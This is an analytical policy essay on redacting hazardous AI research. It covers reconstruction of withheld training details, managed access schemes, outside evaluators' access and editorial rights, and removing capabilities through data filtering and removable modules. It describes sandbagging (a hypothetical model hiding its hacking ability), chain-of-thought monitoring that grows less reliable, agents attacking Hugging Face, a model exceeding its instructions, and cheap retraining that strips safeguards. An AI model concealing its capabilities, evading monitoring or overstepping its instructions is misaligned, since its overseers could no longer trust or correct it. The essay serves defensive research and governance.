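The finished recipe beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. The table lists a gain for each change, but the gains depend partly on the order in which the team added the changes, so the table can't establish which one matters most. DeepSeek may also have solved the same problems differently, so the result doesn't show what it did. But the missing details made a difference of at least 17 points, and a capable team replaced them in about two months. The team then published its code, data and settings, so others didn't have to repeat the work.

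Other groups took a quicker route, using R1 itself to replace training data that DeepSeek had withheld. DeepSeek had trained smaller models on 800,000 examples, mostly of worked reasoning, but did not release the examples. Since R1's weights were public, anyone could use it to generate new ones. Zhang, Deng and colleagues list eight replacement datasets by May 2025, with between 817 and 1.4 million examples. One project, Light-R1, used roughly 79,000 examples to train a model of the same size as DeepSeek's largest Qwen-based one. It scored 73.0 on the 2024 AIME, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's. Light-R1 was one of only two of the eight projects that clearly reported removing test questions from their training data, so its score is better evidence than most. A review body that withholds a dataset should check whether a model it is releasing could generate a substitute.

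### AI agents as replicators

AI research agents, which are models that write code, run experiments and interpret the results with little supervision, could make reconstruction easier by taking over the labour. How much they help depends on how much of each trial's cost is labour rather than computing.

Suppose a reader needs 100 trials to find a missing setting. On a small model, each trial might need $10 of computing and $500 of a programmer's time, for a total of $51,000. If agents reduce the labour to $5 a trial, the total falls to $1,500. On a large model, each trial might need $100,000 of computing and $5,000 of labour, for a total of $10.5 million. Reducing the labour by the same 99% saves less than 5% of that. These figures are invented, but agents should still save a much larger share of the total on small models than on large ones, unless they also choose better experiments and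 so need fewer trials.

Falling prices strengthen the effect for small models. In 2019 Leahy's full-size run took about a week, and he learned only afterwards that his settings were poor. At Karpathy's 2026 price, the money originally spent on training GPT-2 would pay for nearly 600 three-hour runs. An agent with mediocre judgement could make many bad guesses and still find settings that work.

Agents would probably help most with work like Leahy's, much of which went into learning unfamiliar software and tracking down errors that its documentation didn't explain. They might also be good at collecting pieces from related papers, since this requires a lot of reading and little equipment. It is less clear whether they could do what the ByteDance team did, which was to notice from the training curves that the model's answers were becoming too similar, work out why, and invent a remedy. An agent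 with only a computer also can't produce laboratory measurements that nobody has published.

All of this is inferred from how people did the work. An agent's success at rerunning published code wouldn't settle the question either, because the code already contains the details that a redaction removes. A fair test would hide those details from the agent and ask it to reproduce the result.

A review body could run that test on a manuscript it is reviewing. It would give an agent the redacted draft, access to the published literature and a fixed computing budget, then have the authors judge the agent's output. If the agent reproduces the result, the redaction is too weak. If it fails, the review body learns less, because an attacker may have more money, more skill or a newer agent. The test would also have to run on a secure system, since a successful agent would produce what the redaction was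 meant to withhold.

### Which details are hardest to recover

Readers can most easily replace material that anyone can collect or generate again. The Brown students rebuilt GPT-2's data from public web pages, and using different cleaning rules did little harm. A reward that fits in one sentence, such as "check whether the final answer is correct", is also impossible to protect once the paper has described it.

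Training settings fall in between. Leahy's poor choices ruined his copy, but the Brown students avoided the problem by borrowing settings from similar published work. So even when each trial is expensive, settings are hard to recover only if nobody has published anything similar.

Redactions probably hold up best when they cover data that specialists produced by hand or in a laboratory, or rewards that show no sign of working until other pieces are in place. Computing power is a further barrier. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that many people lacked enough of it to modify or even load released large models, let alone develop their own. Most attackers could not use even the full recipe for a model that costs $100 million to train, the figure Tom's Hardware gives for GPT-4.

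The evidence is good for the easy cases, where separate teams rebuilt well-known models and reported their scores. It is much weaker for the hard ones because people seldom write up failed replications, although *DAPO* cites seven other projects that had run into similar trouble with DeepSeek's method. GPT-2 and R1 were famous, and many honest researchers wanted copies. A hazardous paper on an obscure subject may attract few replicators, so these examples may exaggerate the risk. They are also a poor guide to what a government could do in secret.

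For a celebrated result on a small model, a reviewer should assume that *r* will approach 1 within about a year. In the illustrative model, redaction is never the best choice when *r* is that high. But the illustrative model does not account for time, and a redaction that fails after a year may still be worth making if defenders can use that year.

### When a delay is enough

A delay is enough if defenders can finish their work before attackers can replace the missing details. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, criticised OpenAI's policy on these grounds in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe. He pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. A month is reasonable for a flaw that a programmer can patch, but there was no patch for GPT-2. The obvious defence was a reliable detector.

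The detector was not ready after nine months. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable one would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and 95% falls short of that. Suppose machines wrote 10,000 of a million posts. A detector that is right about 95% of posts of either kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote, so most of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

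The delay did not produce that defence. It worked better for finding out how serious the danger was, because OpenAI and its partners could study the smaller versions in use before the company released the largest. A delay can serve this purpose even if no defence is coming, provided the review body decides in advance what it wants to learn.

Prevention is much harder, because the missing material must stay out of reach for as long as it is dangerous. Redactions that depend on the cost of computing weaken at a rate reviewers can roughly estimate. If the price of a $43,000 training run falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, an imitator with $5,000 can afford it after a little over two years. At the same rate, a $100 million run would take five years to fall to $1 million. GPT-2's price may be a poor guide to the price of much larger models, but a review body that relies on cost should at least set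 a date for checking the cost again.

Redaction would work less well for the university group that removed the safety training from six open-weight models. Each run of its procedure costs a few hundred dollars, so an imitator could try 100 combinations of settings for perhaps $30,000, possibly within weeks. If the developers need six months to make their next models more robust, redacting the settings won't give them enough time. An embargo with private disclosure to the developers would suit the group better.

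## Showing the unredacted version to selected readers

Redaction hinders defenders much less if the people who need the missing details can still get them. The bird-flu board wanted this in 2011, but no agency was willing to distribute the details. AI researchers have an advantage because they can often let approved people use a model or dataset on a server without giving them a copy.

### How managed access works

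*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out a detailed scheme for managing access to AI models trained on biological data. Carter and Butchello developed it after studying six cases where developers or funders had tried or considered managed access. Most of the steps would also suit the safety team in the earlier example, which trained a model to hide its ability to help with cyberattacks.

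The organisation that holds the material first sorts it by how much it would help an attacker. Carter and Butchello use four risk levels. They suggest a higher level for a tool that learned from new laboratory data, can produce designs unlike anything already documented, or works across many kinds of organism. They also treat the parts of a model separately. For example, if a developer releases the code and training data but withholds the weights, this restricts access only if attackers can't afford to retrain the model. The safety team could publish its findings, let testers use the altered model, and share the reward formula only with the few groups that need to repeat the training.

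The organisation then checks who is asking. The checks get stricter as the risk rises, but they are one step more lenient for people who use the tool on the developer's server.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | The same people, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable people with a relevant affiliation |
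| High | The same people, if they have a specific project that needs the tool | The same people, if they have a reason to use the tool |

The lightest check may require only an institutional email address. To confirm that somebody has a good reason, the organisation might hold a video call or look at a passport, and search for publications or other signs of scientific work. For a specific project, it might ask for funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

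These checks favour people at rich, established institutions. Connor Leahy, who rebuilt GPT-2 as an undergraduate, could have passed an email check but might have failed one that asked for publications. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed therefore wanted flexible criteria and a person rather than a program deciding. One expert pointed out that scientists may not want to identify themselves if they fear their research interests could cost them funding. At the National Academies workshop, Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules.

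Approved users also have to accept terms. For medium and high risks, Carter and Butchello recommend a licence that forbids users from passing the tool on, possibly requiring a signature instead of a click. A licence probably deters a university researcher with a job to lose more than it would a criminal, so it can't replace the earlier checks.

A developer that keeps the tool on its own server can record how people use it. Even simple records, such as the number of requests from each user, can reveal unusual activity. The developer can then ask the user for an explanation or refuse the user's requests. It can no longer do this once somebody downloads the weights, because it can log the download but not what happens afterwards. Carter and Butchello consider many of the monitoring methods underdeveloped.

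Finally, the organisation needs to set a date or an event that will end the restrictions, as it would in a redaction notice. Otherwise, the people who hold the files have little reason to release them, because they would be blamed for any misuse and get little credit for the research they made possible.

Small organisations told Carter and Butchello that giving selected readers access involves hosting charges, legal fees and staff time to check applicants. Academic groups may also struggle to keep a scheme going when staff leave. A shared platform could spread these costs, but one run by the US government might put off researchers in other countries.

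Reviewers can use the illustrative model to estimate how many people can receive the unredacted version before the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit. In the first example, redaction kept 70% of the safety value and scored 49 when the chance of reconstruction was 0.3. Suppose that managed access raises the share to 90%, the penalty doubles from 5 to 10, and a leak would be as harmful as full publication. The score becomes 68 − 70*l*, where *l* is the chance of a leak, so managed access is better than redaction alone if *l* is below about 0.27. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, managed access remains better with up to 31 recipients. The numbers are invented, but a short list is usually better because each of the first few defenders probably adds more safety value than the thirtieth.

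### The protein study held by IBBIS

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues), a study whose most sensitive data are available only on application. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but the software can miss a dangerous order that looks different enough from them. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign a hazardous protein so that it kept its predicted shape but no longer triggered the software. The study reports that thousands of redesigned versions passed undetected.

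Microsoft first told a few trusted contacts in government and industry. The team later repeated the test with 72 hazardous proteins, and software developers updated their tools. In a Microsoft Research podcast, the authors explain that they used predicted structure to judge which redesigned proteins were likely to work. The updated tools flagged more of these than the old ones had. The team told DNA companies worldwide in about July 2024, when the companies could get the fix along with the warning.

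Wittmann recalls that the first software fix took a week or two, whereas the team spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what the paper should contain. Some advisers opposed ever sharing such information, while others thought nobody could build defences without it. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

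The authors responded by placing the sensitive files with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and one of the paper's authors, describes three tiers of restricted material:

- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software flagged
- the code that the team used to produce them

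Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* outlines the procedure:

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS with a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application.
3. If the committee approves, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.
4. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the risk subsides.
5. If IBBIS can't continue, a trusted organisation takes over.

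Alexanian says that most people with a recognisable affiliation and a reason for asking should be able to get the data. IBBIS gives rejected applicants a list of reasons and lets them reply. This helps protect people with unusual careers, since a committee could otherwise mistake an unfamiliar institution for a suspicious one.

The scheme avoided two problems that had stopped the bird-flu plan. IBBIS had agreed to run it, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund it indefinitely. Defenders also needed the restricted files less urgently, because the updated software was already in use. If a fix had not yet been found, a review body would have to give more people access, and sooner.

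The authors used managed access but still made more of the work public. Alexanian notes that they added a lot of information between the December 2024 preprint and the final paper. For each item, they asked what somebody might do with it and whether publishing it would change the risk. This is a better test than asking whether an item sounds dangerous, and it gives cautious reviewers something specific to argue about.

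The restrictions probably hold back unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The team used open-source tools, so a skilled group could build a similar system without IBBIS's help. The record of what the software flagged is harder to recreate, because an outsider would also need access to the screening tools.

Later research makes the withheld data look somewhat less dangerous. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues) reports laboratory tests of the design method on harmless proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) interprets those results as evidence that current AI tools may not be able to redesign a protein enough to escape the updated software while keeping the protein functional. It also reports tests of four updated screening tools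 on shorter pieces of DNA, in which two worked well without further changes and the other two improved after upgrades.

These findings are reassuring only about companies that use updated software, and Wittmann and colleagues expect the software to become less effective as AI design tools improve. A committee that wanted to relax the restrictions because of these findings would therefore have to consider whether the files could become more dangerous after it was too late to recall them.

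The 2026 authors again left their supplementary data with IBBIS, so the arrangement has at least worked well enough for some of the same researchers to use it twice. To judge whether it works for other people, outsiders would need to know how many people applied, how many IBBIS rejected, how long applicants waited and whether anyone leaked the files. IBBIS could publish all of this without revealing anything hazardous.

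### Reporting tiers for biological safety tests

James Diggans, another author of the *Science* paper, told the National Academies workshop that researchers needed a shared vocabulary for information hazards so that they "don't talk past each other". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, has proposed such a vocabulary for tests of whether a model could help someone create a biological threat. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a test report by audience.

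| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question and field; outline of the methods; participants' expertise; models tested; harmless sample tasks; how the testers calculated the results; main findings; limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers | Detailed accounts of possible attacks; full methods; detailed interpretation of the results; techniques used to improve the model's performance |
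| Those directly responsible for the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government | Specific weaknesses that attackers could exploit; training data used to raise the model's biology scores; private datasets |

The results can move an item from one tier to another. For example, testers would normally name the model, but they might withhold the name if they found a serious weakness that nobody had fixed. They could share the weakness more widely after the developer fixed it or after a set period, such as 12 months. The set period is useful because a developer could otherwise keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. But for open-weight models, waiting 12 months may be no safer than waiting one month, since old copies remain in use.

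The Forum's experts disagreed most clearly about the techniques that testers use to get the best performance from a model, such as extra training. Many wanted testers to publish these techniques, but too few agreed to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, testers could report how many hours they had spent and what general kinds of technique they used.

Some experts also wanted more openness whenever a developer claims that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. That seems right, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's outline of its malicious training of gpt-oss would be detailed enough under the Forum's general rule, but the stricter rule these experts wanted would have required the company to give a better account of its effort.

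The Forum drew up the tiers with experts, but its members are companies that would have to disclose the information. It gives both misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons for withholding training data, so readers can't tell which reason applied, as with the GPT-4 report.

### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator can check a company's claims without publishing everything behind them, but only if the company provides enough access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels:

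| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible word | Substantial | A significant increase in capability |
| AL3 | All internal data, and permission to train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large increase in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

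An evaluator with AL1 access to the hypothetical model that hides its hacking ability might ask it hundreds of questions and get nothing but failures. With AL3 access, she could retrain it on hacking tasks or look for signs of the ability in its internal data. If she only had AL1 access, she should say so in her report, because "we found no dangerous ability" is a much weaker conclusion when she could only ask questions.

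How much time evaluators get also matters. Pre-release evaluations have lasted from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with so little time can run existing tests but may not have time to design a new one after an odd result.

Giving evaluators deeper access makes it easier for a company's secrets to leak. Evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and parts of its design from the probabilities it assigns to words. A person who evaluates several companies' models may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The proposal lists precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms for reading documents. Special software could let evaluators run some tests without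 seeing the underlying files, but it is still too slow and cumbersome to use reliably on a large scale.

Precautions like these control what an evaluator takes out of the building, but she and the company still have to agree on what she may publish.

### Who controls the redactions

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish.

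The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to competitors. One person said the parties had discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Neither measure requires a company to edit a report, so a company that uses both has less need for editorial control.

Anthropic responded that the report did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI responded that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major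 redactions.

OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it depends on how much counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the definition of confidential information covers everything an evaluator learns inside the company, the right to redact a report is almost a right to approve it.

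Anthropic offered better terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that the parties define these categories in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

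Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic puts SecureBio in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission and publicly challenge redactions, but they receive less information than METR. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company until then, whether or not Anthropic intends it.

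OpenAI had already removed nonpublic information from a report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, on their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

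The week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that researchers from METR and Redwood had also worked inside the company on a pilot assessment of its safety systems. According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Readers can't tell from that statement alone whether the redacted findings were alarming, reassuring or merely useful to a competitor.

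### Risk information that is also a trade secret

Anthropic employees may speak to METR's staff as they would to a colleague who works on risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures. The first two exceptions are common in business and cover information that is rarely essential for judging a model. The third leaves an important gap in METR's access. Anthropic excluded architectures because it thought that information had a high risk of leaking.

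An architecture is a model's internal design. Competitors who learned of a better design could save a great deal of research, so companies guard this information closely. But the design can also determine whether people can supervise the model. OpenAI's researchers, for example, read the chains of thought of the company's agents to find out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning internally instead of in a chain of thought. This could make the model both more capable and harder to monitor, so a safety warning that explained the change would also reveal a trade secret.

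OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after suspecting them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. The three had raised concerns internally about architectures that might make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation.

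Outsiders can't settle that disagreement without the evidence. Whoever is right, the dispute may seriously harm evaluation. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and although he has an obvious interest in the dispute, the fear is plausible. Even evaluators with full access to the files depend on employees to tell them which ones matter.

An evaluator who knows nothing about a model's architecture can still measure some of the risk. Suppose that people reading the chain of thought detect 90% of deliberate misbehaviour in an old model but only 60% in its successor. The evaluator can report the decline, but she can't easily tell whether the new design, the training or a flaw in her test caused it, and she can't predict whether the next model will be worse. The company could help by telling her, for example, whether the new design allows more reasoning between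 written steps. That would reveal much less than a diagram of the architecture, though competitors might still learn from it which direction to explore.

Sometimes a company can tell readers what they need to know without revealing confidential details, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that it had put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's chains of thought. Before arguing about deleting a finding, companies and evaluators should look for a less detailed statement like this that could replace it.

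### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to disclose major redactions, which OpenAI says it already allows. This prevents readers from mistaking an edited report for a complete one. But a company might consider a redaction trivial when the evaluator considers it crucial. Readers learn more if the evaluator can also say whether the missing material would change the conclusions, as METR and Redwood did in their report on Hugging Face. METR's right to criticise Anthropic's redactions is a stronger safeguard still, because an unjustified redaction could embarrass Anthropic.

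Evaluators could also label each redaction as safety, commercial or both. To decide, they could ask the question suggested earlier for the GPT-4 report, which is whether the company would still withhold the item if every competitor already had it. A way around a model's safeguards would get a safety label, since attackers could still use it. Most architectural details would probably get a commercial label, because few attackers could afford to build a frontier model from them.

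Different labels could lead to different rules. A safety redaction might last until the company had fixed the weakness, while a commercial one might expire after a year or two, when competitors had moved on. The evaluator could also let a commercial redaction remove the technical detail behind a finding about risk, but not the finding itself. A company could still call a commercial secret a safety matter, so an evaluator who has seen the full text should choose the labels or be free to dispute them. In a few cases, a label beside each gap would show attackers which gaps to investigate, and it would be safer to give only the total number of redactions of each kind for the whole report.

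A neutral arbiter could settle the remaining disputes by reading the full passage, hearing from both sides, and deciding whether to keep, cut or rewrite it. Rewriting would often be the best choice when the passage contains an architectural secret. For example, "a new component lets the model reason without writing" might become "a design change reduced the reliability of monitoring", which keeps the warning without revealing what changed in the design.

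Choosing the arbiter is harder. A government institute might have the technical staff and secure facilities, but companies may worry about political pressure or leaks to other agencies. A retired judge would be more independent but would need technical advisers, each of whom could leak the secret. The arbiter would also have to work quickly, since a warning about a model loses value if it appears months after the release. A company could accept a deadline of ten working days, after which the evaluator's wording would stand unless the arbiter had found a danger of misuse.

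No company has to accept such an arrangement. The White House accord of September 2026 included independent evaluation but didn't specify how to carry it out. Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering, because banks don't choose their examiners and can't dismiss them after a critical report. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

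An arbiter can't restore a sentence the evaluators decided not to write. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so. METR and Redwood's account of their drafting supports her claim. Evaluators would have less reason to hold back if they had a legal right of access, or at least a contract that the company couldn't end because it disliked a report.

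## Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities removed

Even if a review body redacts every training detail from a paper, publishing the model's weights still releases the dangerous capability, because someone who downloads them doesn't need to reproduce the training. The hypothetical safety team could withhold its reward formula and training examples, but if it published the altered model, an attacker could use the model's hidden hacking ability.

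Refusal training doesn't solve this, because it leaves the knowledge in the model and the university group could remove the refusals cheaply. *Unlearning*, further training meant to make a finished model forget a subject, has not worked much better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of retraining could consistently undo earlier unlearning methods.

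Alternatively, a developer can keep the capability out of the released weights, which amounts to redacting the model as well as the paper. It can leave hazardous material out of the training data, or it can train the model so that what it learns from that material sits in separate modules, and then delete those modules before release.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

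1. A program searched each document for terms from a list associated with such threats. It passed more than 90% of the documents without further checks.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to discard.

The second stage keeps harmless documents that the word list flagged, since a word like "pathogen" often appears in ordinary biology. The two stages together used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

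To measure what the models had lost, the team used a public test whose biology questions are a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team observed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

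These models were weak, though. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biology test, and none could compete with the best open models of their size. The tests also can't show every side effect of discarding one document in twelve.

Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents, but can be rude or compliant without having learned any particular fact. If they are right, filtering could remove knowledge of pathogens but would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions.

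Developers of biological models can filter training data by type of organism instead of by topic. Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA sequences, has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then predicted those genomes poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, the model produced only random DNA when asked for the excluded viruses. Evo 2 was still competitive with leading protein models at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins.

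Nobody has trained an unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so it is hard to tell how much of this weakness the exclusion caused. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a different type of model in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained both versions of a protein model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

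Filtering out viral proteins reduced performance on viruses more in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the average loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no measurable difference for some others. A review body should therefore ask for results on the specific organisms it is worried about.

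### Confining the capability to removable modules

With filtering, a developer would have to train twice to get a public model without virology and a complete one for approved researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to get both from one training run. Its authors are mainly from Anthropic and the AI company AE Studio.

Their method, called GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive subject. Training then works as follows:

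1. When the model trains on ordinary text, it updates its shared core. Some of the time it also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.
2. When it trains on text labelled as virology, it switches on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
3. Before release, the developer deletes the virology module, which takes most of the specialised knowledge with it.

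The team trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers. The models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The team could delete any combination of the four modules, so one model had 16 possible versions.

Roland and colleagues report each result as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to do equally well. A score of 0.6 on virology means the altered model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the subjects it was meant to keep, and filtering averaged 0.96. On one subject that both were meant to remove, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. In the experiment with real scientific text, GRAM again scored close to filtering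 on both the sensitive subjects and everything else, and it took a fifth as much training as five separately filtered models.

The score is probably as high as 0.61 partly because a small model's progress in any subject is mostly progress in handling language, which the core can still do. The gap between kept and deleted subjects widened as the team increased the models' size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the team ran the two largest sizes only once each, and one result for the largest GRAM model was anomalous.

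GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when labels were missing, which matters because a developer will not recognise every hazardous document. When the team labelled only half the data, filtering left the models with an average score of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lose, while GRAM left them with 0.60. A filter lets an unlabelled virology paper through, so the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, the virology module already specialises in such text and seems to absorb most of what the model learns from the paper.

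The method also creates a security problem that filtering avoids. The developer still has the deleted module, and switching it back on restores the capability. Anyone who stole that small file could presumably attach it to any public copy of the core. A developer that keeps the complete model for managed access would have to protect the modules as carefully as the weights of a dangerous model.

### Attempts to restore what was removed

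Someone who has the weights can train the model further on the missing subject. Four teams tested this, with very different resources.

| Study | Model | What the testers used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language model, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens on the subject | Filtering resisted more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards |
| Wei and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Viral sequences; under 30 hours on one AI chip | Part of the ability returned |
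| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein model, 3 billion parameters | The sequences that the filter had removed; under $80 of computing | Nearly all of the ability returned |
| Roland and colleagues | Language models, up to 5 billion parameters | About 0.5 million tokens on the subject | GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, and better than unlearning |

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that Evo 2 quickly learned to predict viruses closely related to those in the new training data, but had much more trouble with distant relatives. Despite the exclusion, the team could also extract predictions from the model's internal data without retraining it, and these were about as good as those of a protein model with unfiltered training data. But the predictions were not very good in absolute terms. Retraining raised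 the average correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The test of GRAM was much easier to withstand than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues describe their tester as a "limited adversary" and expect that more data would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. Their result is good evidence that GRAM would withstand a casual attempt to restore the capability, but weak evidence that it would withstand a determined one.

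Computing costs won't stop many people. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would be enough to reverse the safeguard and would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anybody who can manage 100 steps of retraining can probably manage thousands, but they expect good training material to be harder to find. The dataset they used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, and a collection of truly hazardous text could be harder to assemble.

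The protein filter was so easy to undo partly because the sequences it removed are in public databases. Filtering offers more protection when the missing material is scarce, and against people who can't retrain a model, though the second advantage may shrink. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filters slow or deter attackers but don't block them, and that language models can help people remove such safeguards.

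Maiwald and colleagues suggest that restoring the removed capabilities could take a lot of computing in much larger models. In their tests, the computing needed rose roughly 9- to 16-fold from 150 million to 650 million parameters, but only 3- to 6-fold from 650 million to 3 billion. This growth is too irregular to predict how much computing a model a hundred times larger would need.

So in the illustrative model, *r* may be close to 1 for a skilled group with access to the missing material and close to 0 for a novice. A review body should have someone try to restore the capability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base its decision on the restored model rather than on the filtered model's low scores.

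### Users can supply the missing knowledge

A user may not need to retrain the model, because she can paste a scientific paper into her question or connect the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still find answers in the text provided, even though they lacked the facts themselves.

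O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That is fair for a question with a one-line answer, but less convincing for a capable model that could read a hundred papers, identify which ones conflict and explain them to a novice. The models in the study were too weak to test that kind of help.

Their other reply is to combine filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Models with this training did badly even when given a passage containing the answer. On its own, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the team retrained the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. Filtering was unaffected by such retraining, so each method covers a weakness of the other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and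 supplied the passage.

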